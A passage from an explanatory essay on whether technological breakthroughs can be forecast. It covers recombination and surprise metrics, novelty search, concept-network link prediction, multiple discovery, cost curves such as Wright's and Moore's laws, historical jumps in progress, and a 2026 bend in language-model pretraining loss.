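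Aird points out that even more people knew than this suggests. Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons programmes of their own, and Soviet leaders knew of the American and German ones. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on fission. He concluded from this that American and British physicists must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

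The Wrights were slow to gain recognition at first because people didn't believe they had flown, though secrecy often gets the blame here too. In 1904 and 1905 the brothers flew over a cow pasture near Dayton, beside a public road and a tram line. They invited the local newspapers to the first trial, but the engine ran badly, and after a second disappointing day no reporter came back. Kelly, their authorised biographer, later asked a Dayton editor why his paper had printed nothing when passengers kept coming in to report what they had seen. "We just didn't believe it," the editor said. Kelly thinks that articles like Newcomb's had convinced editors that flight was impossible.

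On 5 October 1905 Wilbur flew 24 miles in 38 minutes. That same month an army board told the brothers that it would not consider a flying machine until someone had brought one "to the stage of practical operation". The brothers then stopped flying in public for nearly three years because they feared that rivals would copy their designs, according to The Henry Ford's *The Wrights*, and more people began to doubt them. During this gap Newcomb published his book, which argued that no practical machine could carry people long distances through the air. Scientific American declared the brothers' claims beyond doubt in May 1908, after they flew again in front of witnesses.

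## Unlikely combinations of existing knowledge

Nearly every part of the Wrights' aeroplane resembled something that already existed. Other people had built gliders, petrol engines and propellers, and the chains that turned the aeroplane's propellers worked like those on the bicycles the brothers sold. Many economists and sociologists think most inventions and discoveries arise through recombination, the joining of existing things or ideas that nobody had joined before. *Suspense and Surprise in the Book of Technology* (Kwon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Thomas Edison's light bulb, whose patent falls into four established classes of technology, including one for electric lamps and one that covers shaping the filament.

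Even if new things are combinations of old ones, a forecaster cannot check every combination, because the number of combinations grows too fast. A hundred components give 4,950 pairs, which one person could look through in a few weeks, but they also give 161,700 triples and about 3.9 million groups of four. There are about 2¹⁰⁰, or 1.3 × 10³⁰, groups of all sizes, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need 40 trillion years. Each additional component doubles the total, and every successful invention can become a component of later ones.

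Counts of possible combinations exaggerate the difficulty of forecasting, because most combinations are nonsense that no expert would consider. But they also understate it, because a list of parts leaves out how to put them together. Samuel Langley's flying machine and the Wrights' would be the same entry on such a list, since both had wings, a petrol engine and propellers, but Langley's crashed into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew.

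### Measuring surprise

A forecaster who cannot check every combination needs a way to rank them. Feng Shi and James Evans built one from 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. They described it in a 2019 preprint, *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise*, and in the published version, *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (2023).

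They treated each paper as a set of keywords, such as the names of diseases, chemicals and laboratory methods that librarians attach to medical articles. For each year, they fitted a model to the papers published up to then. The model gives every keyword a set of probabilities of belonging to various hidden groups, which turn out to resemble scientific fields. The surprise of a combination h is

surprise(h) = −log Σ_d Π_i θ(i, d),

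where θ(i, d) is the probability that keyword i belongs to group d. The product runs over the keywords in the combination and the sum runs over the groups, so the quantity inside the logarithm is the probability that all the keywords belong to the same group.

Suppose there are only two groups. If two keywords each have a 90% chance of belonging to the first group, the probability that they share a group is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which gives a surprise of 0.2. If the second keyword instead has a 90% chance of belonging to the second group, the probability falls to 0.18 and the surprise rises to 1.7.

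To predict which combinations would appear the following year, Shi and Evans multiplied this probability by a measure of how prominent each keyword already was. They then drew 10,000 pairs, each with one combination that did appear and one random combination of the same size, and checked how often the model had ranked the real one higher. This share, called the AUC, was 98% in biomedicine, 97% in physics and 95% for patents, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

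The test is easier than it sounds, because randomly chosen medical keywords rarely describe a plausible paper. Still, the result suggests that most researchers stay close to what they and their colleagues have already done.

### Contents and contexts

Shi and Evans scored each paper a second time, using the journals it cited instead of its keywords. They call the keywords its contents and the journals its contexts. Contents are surprising when researchers have seldom combined them, perhaps because earlier attempts failed. Surprising contexts come from fields whose researchers seldom draw on each other's work, so they may never have thought of the combination.

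The scores for surprising contexts and surprising contents are almost uncorrelated. A 1997 paper on BLAST, a program for searching databases of proteins and DNA, scored higher than 97% of papers for its contexts but higher than only 15% for its contents. It drew on both computing and biology but reported no startling biological finding, and it became one of the 15 most cited papers ever. The 1985 paper that introduced Fura-2, a fluorescent dye that reveals calcium inside cells, was in the 99th percentile on both scores.

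Surprising papers were more likely to become influential. Shi and Evans counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 10% most cited of its year. Biomedical papers with the most surprising contents were twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising contexts four times as likely. Papers that were extreme on both scores were about five times as likely, so nearly half were hits. Nobel-winning papers had surprising contents but less surprising contexts than average, perhaps because the people who award prizes mostly belong to one discipline.

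Shi and Evans also examined where surprising work came from. Authors with varied careers and teams with varied members did somewhat better than others. The strongest predictor was the distance between the journals where the authors had published before and the journal where the new paper appeared. Papers with the greatest distance were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. For patents, this distance made no significant difference, and the most surprising patents were only twice as likely as a random one to be hits.

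Shi and Evans say in their discussion that improbability can predict up to 50% of outsized impact. That overstates the result, because 50% is the proportion of papers that were hits within a very small group. They sorted papers into thirty bands on each score, and the group contains only papers in the top band on both. The scores are nearly independent, so about one paper in 900 would qualify, and those papers would account for roughly one in 180 of all hits.

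Hits are also far more common than breakthroughs. The analysis of surprise in biomedicine covered about ten million papers, so about a million were hits by definition. Every paper in the data had also already passed peer review. In the preprint, Shi and Evans warn that researchers who deliberately pursued strange combinations would mostly produce nonsense and succeed much less often than those in the study. Their map mainly shows which areas too many researchers have already explored.

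This is still a problem for forecasters. The model predicts ordinary papers well, but the published papers it ranked as least likely have the best chance of being important.

### Suspense and surprise in patents

Kwon and colleagues distinguish inventions that nobody expected from inventions that people expected long before they arrived. They call the second kind suspenseful, and a flying car would be an example. They looked at US patents from 1840 to 2015, which the patent office had sorted into 438 broad classes, and recorded when a patent first combined each pair of classes. Inventors had combined 63,696 of the 95,703 possible pairs by 2015.

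Their model gives every pair of classes a score between 0 and 1 each year. A pair scores high if both classes are popular and tend to appear alongside the same other classes, and it counts as expected when its score passes 0.68. Of the pairs that inventors combined, 53,533 had passed that threshold at some earlier time, and 16,723 were below it in the year before the combination. Both figures include 9,131 pairs that had passed the threshold but were below it again the year before inventors combined them.

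At any given time, about 20,000 expected pairs had not yet been combined. Kwon and colleagues describe them as a stable reservoir of "ideas in the air". The model's AUC was only 77%, and its main weakness was that it could suggest many plausible combinations but not predict which would appear the next year. Calling a combination "expected" is also a weak claim, because the scores are ranks and roughly a third of all pairs therefore pass the threshold in any year.

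Suspenseful combinations did better than average, both in citations and in their effect on the owner's stock market value, and they did better the longer they had been expected. Surprising combinations did worse on average, although a few were very important. About half of Edison's 153 new pairs and two thirds of Nikola Tesla's 50 were surprising, compared with about a quarter of all new pairs.

This conflicts with the finding that the most surprising patents are twice as likely to be hits. One possible reason is that Kwon and colleagues' score depends on popularity. A pair can count as surprising merely because one of its classes is small, and patents in small fields have fewer later patents to cite them. Shi and Evans left popularity out of their surprise score and used much finer categories. Until someone compares the two methods on the same patents, the claim that surprise predicts impact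 is much better supported for scientific papers than for inventions.

Some breakthroughs are not especially unlikely combinations of existing knowledge. In *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?*, Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues (2026) scored patents on their impact, their novelty and how far they made earlier work obsolete. They calibrated the measure on patents by members of the National Inventors Hall of Fame, and concluded that a patent is only as paradigm-shifting as its lowest score. But the patent on the polymerase chain reaction, the method of copying DNA on which much of modern biotechnology depends, scored extremely high on impact and on making earlier work obsolete, and lower on novelty. Few biologists would call it a lesser breakthrough for that reason, so the rule probably requires too much novelty.

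### Stepping stones

Ranking combinations by how plausible they look can also miss breakthroughs that depend on steps that seem unrelated to them. For example, Thompson and Ritchie learned to program the first Unix machine by writing a space game. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) studied this problem with simulated robots in mazes.

The program started with a population of small, simple neural networks, had each one steer a robot for a fixed time, bred new networks from those with the best scores, and repeated. In the ordinary version, a robot scored more the closer it finished to the goal. The hard maze had dead ends that came close to the goal, while the true route first led away from it. Robots that drove into a dead end therefore scored well, and their descendants kept ending up there.

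In the alternative version, which Lehman and Stanley call novelty search, the goal had no effect on the score. A robot that finished at position x scored

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

the average distance from x to the k nearest positions μᵢ where other robots had finished, including a stored record of earlier ones. Once many robots had ended up in the same dead end, another one there earned almost nothing, however close it was to the goal. The program checked whether any robot had reached the goal, but only to know when to stop.

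| Maze | Score for nearness to the goal | Score for novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs succeeded | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not run |

In the hard maze, aiming for the goal worked no better than choosing at random, while novelty search nearly always succeeded, after about 35,000 trials on average. In the medium maze, novelty search and aiming for the goal both always succeeded, but novelty search needed only a third as many trials.

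The last row of the table shows that novelty search mostly failed when two outer walls were removed, because a robot could always finish somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside. It had worked in the closed maze because the maze had a limited number of places to go, so a robot that kept finding new ones would eventually find the goal. Research has no comparable limit, as the number of possible combinations shows, so scientists have to rely on their own sense of which novelties are interesting.

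This was early work with small simulations, though Lehman and Stanley also found that novelty search evolved two-legged simulated robots that walked further.

The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) describes several successors. MAP-Elites (2015) keeps the best solution it has found of each type, POET (2019) generates new tasks along with solutions to them, and Go-Explore (2019) returns to promising earlier positions and explores from there. These methods still reward performance, but they also keep a variety of solutions that a search aimed directly at the goal would have discarded.

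The maze results suggest that how close a field seems to its goal is a poor guide to when it will get there. Nuclear power looked out of reach in 1933, and the key step, the discovery of fission, came from chemists who were not looking for a source of energy.

### Predicting how many but not which

According to the summary of Lee Fleming's MIT Sloan Management Review article *Breakthroughs and the 'Long Tail' of Innovation*, the belief that breakthroughs are impossible to predict is "largely erroneous" and comes from looking only at the breakthroughs. Almost all inventions are useless, a few have moderate value, and a very few are breakthroughs. Fleming calls the breakthroughs the long tail of the distribution, and someone who knows the whole distribution can estimate how large the tail will be.

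Suppose that one invention in 1,000 is a breakthrough and that inventions succeed or fail independently. Among 100,000 inventions, a forecaster should expect about 100 breakthroughs and can be about 95% sure that the number will be between 80 and 120, but she does not know which inventions they will be. A company that makes 500 inventions has a 39% chance of getting at least one breakthrough.

Fleming advises managers to watch the number of inventions, their average value and the value of the best ones, because a change that helps one can hurt another. Teams with more varied members produce more inventions, but these are worse on average and vary more in quality. Suppose the value of one team's inventions follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the value of a more varied team's inventions follows one with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If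 a breakthrough is an invention with a value above 4, each of the varied team's inventions is about 40 times as likely to be one.

Patent data give Fleming some support. *Relying on recent and temporally dispersed science predicts breakthrough inventions* (Ke, Teng and Min, 2024) examined 3.7 million US patents and defined hits as those in the top 5% for citations over ten years. Patents that cited scientific papers had twice the odds of becoming hits. Among patents that cited papers, those citing more recent ones were more likely to become hits, unless the papers were all about the same age.

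Doubling the odds that a patent will be a hit raises a 5% chance to about 9.5%, so more than nine in ten such patents would still not be hits. An investor with thousands of patents could profit from the difference, but it helps little in predicting whether a single patent will be a hit. Fleming's argument also depends on the future distribution resembling the past one, which is least certain when a new tool or field appears.

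### Machine forecasts of research links

Some researchers try to predict particular combinations. They build a network of scientific concepts, linking any two that appear in the same papers, and train a program to predict which new links will form. For example, Mario Krenn and colleagues set up a public benchmark with a network of about 64,000 concepts from AI research (*FOS*, 2025).

*Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (Maillart, Chataing and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that predicted which pairs of concepts in quantum computing research would be linked one to five years later, and how strongly. The data came from papers published from 1990 to 2023 and listed in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. Two concepts counted as linked in a given year if enough papers mentioned both, a threshold that rose from two papers in the early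 1990s to seven in 2023. The program based its predictions on 59 features of the concepts and the network of links between them.

The AUC was at least 95% at every distance. Maillart and colleagues repeated the exercise for robotics, advanced materials and brain implants, training the program only on earlier years and testing it on links in 2022 and 2023. The AUC stayed between 95.4% and 96.7% across all four fields, so the program can predict how these networks will develop.

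Maillart and colleagues predict much less than a breakthrough in the ordinary sense. They define a breakthrough as the first meaningful joining of previously separate ideas, and say they forecast only its "structural precursors", meaning links that appear or grow stronger. They have not tested whether the predicted links lead to influential work. A link between quantum computing and logistics would count the same whether it transformed the shipping industry or led to a few minor papers.

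The features that drive the predictions also point towards popular topics. For forecasts five years ahead, the best predictor of a link between two concepts was an existing link between them. For shorter forecasts, it was the number of other concepts linked to both, with rarer concepts counting for more. The best predictor of a link's future strength was the number of links one concept had multiplied by the number the other had.

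Popularity alone can produce a good score on tests of this kind. *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* (2024) compared 26 methods on 90 networks of many kinds. A method that only counted each point's links came thirteenth. Its average AUC was 83%, according to *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity* (2026). This method does well on the usual test because real links mostly involve well-connected points, while the randomly chosen pairs they are compared with mostly do not.

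A program with a high AUC can also raise many false alarms. For example, a program with an AUC of about 96% might flag 90% of the pairs that will form a link and 10% of those that will not. If one pair in 1,000 will form a link, then out of a million pairs the program would flag 900 correctly and 99,900 wrongly.

Checking the program's top choices is more informative. *A research world model of power engineering learns its dynamics* (2026) reports that 72% of the 100 pairs its program ranked highest formed a link within two years, compared with 1.75% of pairs in general. For the top 100 new pairs, the share was 36% for forecasts made in December 2015 and 50% for those made in December 2019. By March 2026, about 90% of the pairs in each set had formed links. Ordinary pairs also had more time to form links by then, but the result fits the patent data, where it was easier to predict whether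 two things would combine than when.

These forecasts are much better than guesswork, but they mostly identify next steps that a well-informed researcher in the field would also consider likely. Shi and Evans's results suggest that the most influential papers more often rank near the bottom of such forecasts. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* adds that networks built from established concepts can miss promising concepts that have only begun to appear.

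Researchers have recently tried to make predictions about new combinations of concepts more useful to forecasters. *Bridging Concepts* (Shin and Whang, 2026) forecasts which unlinked concepts will have a high impact once someone joins them, including concepts absent from the training data. Its method did better than earlier ones on papers from three computer science conferences. *SCoR* (2026) points out that most earlier programs predict only that two concepts will appear together, and tries to predict how they will be related.

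Nuclear fission shows why the relation between linked concepts matters. Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934, so a network built from that year's physics papers would already have linked uranium and neutrons. Hahn and Strassmann's discovery four years later introduced a new concept, fission, which, as Popper's argument would suggest, was not yet in the network for a program to link.

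## What can be foreseen

No program could have found fission in the physics papers of 1934. But within weeks of hearing about Hahn and Strassmann's result, groups in Paris and New York were separately looking for the neutrons that a chain reaction would need. If several people independently reach the same result at about the same time, it probably did not depend on any one of them, and someone who knew the field might have foreseen it.

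### Multiple discovery

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The list includes calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. Ogburn and Thomas argued that every generation has enough able people, so once the necessary knowledge exists, somebody will make the invention.

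In 1961, Robert Merton analysed a larger collection of 264 multiple discoveries that he and Elinor Barber had studied. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 34 had four or more. They also went through about 400 of Lord Kelvin's papers and addresses and found at least 32 discoveries that Kelvin later learned someone else had made too.

Merton concluded that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning discoveries that more than one person makes independently. He thought that when a discovery has only one name attached, it is usually because other people were working towards it and stopped when they saw it in print. This surely happens, but the explanation makes his claim hard to refute, because he could count a discovery with a single author as a multiple that publication had cut short.

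The legal scholar Mark Lemley reviewed the history of famous inventions in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012) and concluded that two or more teams had arrived at nearly all of them at about the same time. He was criticizing patent law, which rewards the first inventor for something that, on this view, the public would soon have had anyway.

One objection to such lists is that many of the multiples were different discoveries or inventions. Joseph Swan in England and Thomas Edison in America both made electric lamps with carbon filaments, but Edison's had a much higher resistance, which let him supply many lamps through thin, affordable copper wires. Thomas Kuhn made a similar point in 1959 about the conservation of energy, which historians often credit to several people in the 1840s. He found that they had started from different problems and had seldom said the same thing. Whether special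 relativity counts as a multiple depends on whether Poincaré's equations are enough without Einstein's account of time.

How much this objection matters depends on what the forecaster needs to know. A gas company in 1875 needed to know whether electric light would soon be a threat, and it made little difference whether the lamp was Swan's or Edison's. But an engineer who wanted to know which design would win could learn little from the fact that several people were trying.

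Another objection is statistical. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared Merton's figures with what luck alone would produce. Suppose that there are 1,000 possible discoveries and that researchers make 1,000 successful attempts, each landing on one of them at random. The share of discoveries that exactly k researchers make is then close to

P(k) = e⁻¹ / k!

| Independent discoverers | Merton's collection | Random model |
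|---|---|---|
| None | – | 368 |
| One | – | 368 |
| Two | 179 | 184 |
| Three | 51 | 61 |
| Four or more | 34 | 19 |

The model fits Merton's counts fairly well, although it predicts too few discoveries with four or more discoverers. In the same model, 368 of the 1,000 possible discoveries go unmade. A long list of multiples is therefore compatible with researchers missing more than a third of what they could have found.

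The share of discoveries that researchers miss depends on how many people are looking. If researchers make an average of three attempts at each discovery instead of one, the share falls to about 5%. Multiple discovery is good evidence that researchers in crowded fields will soon find what is within reach, but weaker evidence about a problem that only a handful of people are working on, such as finding a new theory of gravity in 1910.

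### The right idea at the wrong time

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen makes a related argument about products in *Timing Technology*. He thinks people often predict correctly that something will become possible and that the public will want it, but get the date wrong by years or decades. His main example is the writer Stewart Brand's late-1980s book about the MIT Media Lab's projects. Gwern found that its picture of the future was remarkably accurate, including a version of the smartphone, but that few of the people in it became rich from the ideas they were right about.

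In 1989, a company called General Magic envisioned small networked touchscreen devices much like the ones Apple and Google succeeded with nearly two decades later. The videophone appeared at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and failed so badly that people cited it as proof that nobody wants to be seen on the telephone, but by 2012 Gwern's aunt was making video calls on her iPhone.

Gwern does not count the book's hits and misses, so "remarkably accurate" is one reader's impression, formed thirty years later. The Media Lab was also famous for being ahead of its time, and a forgotten laboratory's forecasts might be much less accurate. His point about timing is better supported, because the failed early products are on record.

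Even someone who correctly predicts a technology and when it will arrive may not know which companies will succeed. The United States had 272 car companies in 1909. Three came to dominate the industry, and two of those later went bankrupt. An investor who was certain in 1909 that cars would replace horses could still have lost everything.

Gwern concludes that repeated failure is a poor reason to abandon a good idea forever. He compares new companies to Thompson sampling, a method for choosing among uncertain options that picks each one as often as it currently seems likely to be the best. The method picks an option less often if it keeps failing, but never rules it out. Similarly, someone tries virtual reality again every few years, and eventually one attempt comes at the right time.

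Virtual reality also suggests that forecasters could do better than wait, by following the prices of components. Jaron Lanier, who sold early headsets, blames their failure on the price of sensors, displays and batteries. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, thinks someone could have built his product for a few thousand dollars in 2007 and for about $500 in 2008, but nobody was paying attention. If both are right, anyone who had followed those prices could have estimated the earliest practical date, though not how long it would take someone to notice that the product had become possible.

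### Curves of cost and performance

Many prices of this kind fall at a fairly steady rate. The best-known case is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and he expected this to continue for at least ten years. In 1975 he changed the expected doubling time to two years. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, his law held for more than 50 years, but that is true only of the two-year rate.

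Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Under Moore's law, with the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years, a chip made 50 years later should have had 2,300 × 2²⁵, or about 77 billion. Apple's M1 Max, released in 2021, had 57 billion. An error of about a quarter is tiny compared with a 25-million-fold increase, although the law looks slightly more accurate here than it was because the M1 Max is also physically much larger. Chip makers also based shared plans on the law and worked to meet them, so it was partly a target.

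An older rule links cost to experience instead of time. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. In general form, Wright's law is

cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b),

where a is the cost of the first unit and b measures how fast producers learn. A 20% fall per doubling means that 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b is about 0.32. If the first aeroplane costs $1 million, the second costs $800,000, the fourth $640,000 and the thousandth about $108,000.

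To get a date from Wright's law, a forecaster also has to predict output. If cumulative output grows by 40% a year, cost in this example falls by about 10% a year, which looks like a slow Moore's law. If that growth slows to 10% a year, cost falls by only 3% a year.

Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested these rules in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They collected yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and sources of energy. For each year, they fitted six formulas to the earlier data only, forecast the later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

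The two laws performed so similarly because the output of most of the technologies had grown exponentially, as in the 40% example. It is therefore hard to tell from the data whether costs fall because of production or merely as time passes. The distinction matters little to a forecaster who expects output to keep growing as before, but it matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels, since the subsidy makes them cheaper in the long run only if production itself brings costs down.

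### How fast the errors grow

Farmer and François Lafond worked out how far to trust such forecasts in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost falls by the same average amount each year, plus or minus a random shock whose standard deviation is K. A forecaster estimates the average from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. In the simplest version of their model, the variance of her error is

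K² (τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate year by year. The second comes from any error in her estimate of the trend. That error grows in proportion to τ, so its square grows with τ².

Solar panels are a realistic example. Their cost fell by about 10% a year, K was about 0.15, and Farmer and Lafond had data on 33 yearly changes. After ten years the model predicts a cost of about 37% of today's. The standard deviation of the error is 0.15 × √(10 + 100/33), or 0.54, so the true figure has roughly a two-in-three chance of falling between 21% and 63%. With only five years of past data, the range would be 16% to 84%.

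The same calculation can give a date. At 10% a year, the cost halves in about seven years. The standard deviation after seven years is 0.44, and dividing it by the yearly fall of 0.10 gives an error of a little over four years. The forecaster should therefore say "seven years, give or take four". That is useful to a power company, but it would not have saved many of the founders in Gwern's essay.

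Farmer and Lafond checked the model by making thousands of forecasts from past data on 53 technologies. In the real data, years of fast progress tended to follow one another, as did years of slow progress, which makes the errors in the solar example about a third larger than the simple formula gives. After they allowed for this, the errors for very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution. The method therefore gives forecasters a tested estimate of their likely error, which they seldom have for breakthroughs.

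But the study left out technologies whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement. A forecaster does not know which technologies will stop improving, so her errors will probably be larger than those in the study. Price records also exist mainly for technologies that were successful enough for someone to keep collecting them.

### How often curves jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched history for sudden jumps in otherwise steady progress and published its main results in 2020. It measured each jump by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and then rose by 101 units more than expected, that would be a jump of 101 years.

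The group found ten events that clearly amounted to more than a century of progress on at least one measure, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and a ceramic that became superconducting at a much higher temperature than any earlier material. About a third of the trends had at least one of these large jumps. This share is best read as an upper limit, since people had suggested many of the trends because they seemed to jump. The trends often covered centuries, and on average a trend had a large jump about once every thousand years.

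Some technological jumps needed no new idea. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was far larger than any ship before it, mainly because somebody was willing to pay for it. A forecaster could have learned that it was coming years ahead by reading the financial news, but would have had little warning from watching shipbuilding techniques.

A jump on one measure can also matter less than it seems. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) draws on the AI Impacts research to argue that the first version of a new technology is nearly always of little practical use. The first transatlantic cable took a day to send a message the length of a couple of tweets, and it failed completely after three weeks. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic took the shortest reasonable route and ended in a crash landing in Ireland. The first steamship to make the crossing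 was slower than a fast sailing ship. Korzekwa attributes this to people sacrificing everything else to do something for the first time, as when engineers adapted a bomber to carry enough fuel for an ocean crossing.

If this holds generally, people have some warning between the first demonstration and the first serious effects. That warning may be short, because progress often speeds up once something works. Before 1945, the brightest artificial light doubled in intensity about every ten years. After the invention of the laser, it doubled every six months for more than 15 years, so a forecast based on the earlier trend would soon have been far too low. The capacity of long-distance telecommunications doubled every six years before optical fibre and every two years afterwards.

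Korzekwa acknowledges that this evidence is weak. He did no systematic count, his examples came from a search for discontinuities, and he estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of his four patterns is mostly wrong. He also gives counterexamples. The first nuclear weapon was devastating because the Manhattan Project had solved the practical problems before it tested anything. Computer hardware kept to Moore's law through several complete changes in the underlying technology.

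### Small steps in electronic parts

AI Impacts looked for rare, large jumps. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, looked for much smaller ones in an ordinary industry. They took about 1.74 million product records from the catalogues of two electronic component distributors. For each measurable property, such as the bandwidth of an amplifier, they found the level that only the best 1% of each year's products reached, and tracked the highest such level so far. They counted a rise of at least 26% in that highest level since the previous observation as an advance.

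In 29 closely studied properties, advances came in 63 separate episodes, 49 of which (77.8%) lasted a single year. On average, the first year of an advance accounted for 79.3% of the improvement over three years. Between advances, the best available product often changed little.

These figures are less striking than they seem. Across a wider set of 204 properties, an advance occurred in about 11% of the observations. If advances happened at random at that rate, about 89% of episodes would last one year, because each advance would have an 89% chance of being followed by a year without one. M'Hamdi and Jeong also acknowledge that tracking the highest level so far necessarily produces steps, and that they have not compared their data with a model of smooth progress.

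Their forecasting test is more informative. For each year from 2005 to 2023, they trained a program only on data from earlier years and had it estimate the chance that each property would advance. One version used four facts about the property's history, such as how long ago it had last advanced. The other added twenty facts about the products on the market, including how many manufacturers were near the top and how fast the runner-up was gaining.

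The extra facts made the forecasts worse. The AUC, the share of pairs that a program ranks correctly, fell by 0.042 on average, and it fell in 15 of the 19 years. The fuller version was also overconfident. When it gave chances of 30% to 40%, advances followed only 10% of the time, though it made just 40 forecasts in that range.

The simpler version was not much good either. M'Hamdi and Jeong report that its Brier score was 0.098. This score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. Someone who gave every property the base rate, an 11% chance every year, would have done at least as well, scoring 0.0975, although she could have known the exact average only afterwards.

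The data left out prices, sales and customers' needs, which M'Hamdi and Jeong think might improve the forecasts. For now, their result suggests that a long-run trend can be a reasonable guide to how much better components will be in ten years, even if the year of the next improvement is almost as hard to predict as a breakthrough.

### When a curve bends

A trend can also change its slope without jumping. Language models such as those behind ChatGPT begin by learning to predict text, a stage that developers call pretraining. Their loss measures how badly they predict:

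L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th piece of text before seeing it. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives the losses of the company's models on a sample of its own computer code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT in 2022, had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the piece that actually came next. A model from 2026 had a loss of about 0.76, or 47%.

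*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, which evaluates AI models, fits two connected straight lines to these loss figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would have taken more than six years at the earlier rate but takes less than one at the later rate. A forecaster who extended the earlier line at the start of 2026 would have been wrong within months, despite having more than three years of data.

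OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work. A commenter on the forum LessWrong suggests more specifically, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The commenter does not claim to know this, but calls it the hypothesis to beat. It fits OpenAI's explanation, and if it is true, the steep part of the curve is a poor guide to the future. Over the whole period from GPT-3.5, the loss fell by about 0.06 a year, which is between the two rates.

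The bend may also be partly an effect of measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for GPT-4o dividing text into longer pieces than GPT-4 did. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so this could have hidden some of the earlier progress and exaggerated the contrast with later progress. But the change happened well before 2026, so it could not have caused the bend itself.

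AI kept improving during the flat part of the curve. Kaplan (2026), writing for the AI company Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and developers reinforce its successes. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses of about 0.90, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Someone watching only the loss would have missed the main source of progress in those years, which was more second-stage training and models that reasoned at length before answering.

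Some, but not all, other measures sped up when these reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that one of its four measures, based on unusual programming problems with five attempts allowed, followed a single straight line throughout. Whether a forecaster sees acceleration in a field can therefore depend on which measure they follow.

A model's loss also does not show what the model will be able to do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, but groundbreaking results began only with a model whose loss was about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Reaching that range from 0.76 would take about five months at the recent rate of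 improvement and about three years at the old rate. He says he does not know what those abilities will be, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet.

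## How often technology forecasts have come true

Famous failed forecasts don't show how often experts are wrong, because they are famous for having failed. Using them that way is selection bias. People who distrust technology forecasts usually cite a few of these failures, such as Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" and Wilbur Wright's prediction that people would not fly for fifty years.

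Aird, in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, argues that four clear mistakes by experts would be almost as easy to find if experts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time. Suppose experts have published 10,000 forecasts, and one mistake in ten is striking enough to become a well-known story. If the experts are right 99% of the time, they have made about 100 mistakes, of which about ten are striking, and the chance of at least four striking ones is 99%. If they are right 1% of the time, there are about 990 striking mistakes, so four are certain to turn up. Hearing four such stories should therefore hardly change anyone's view of which of the two rates is more likely.

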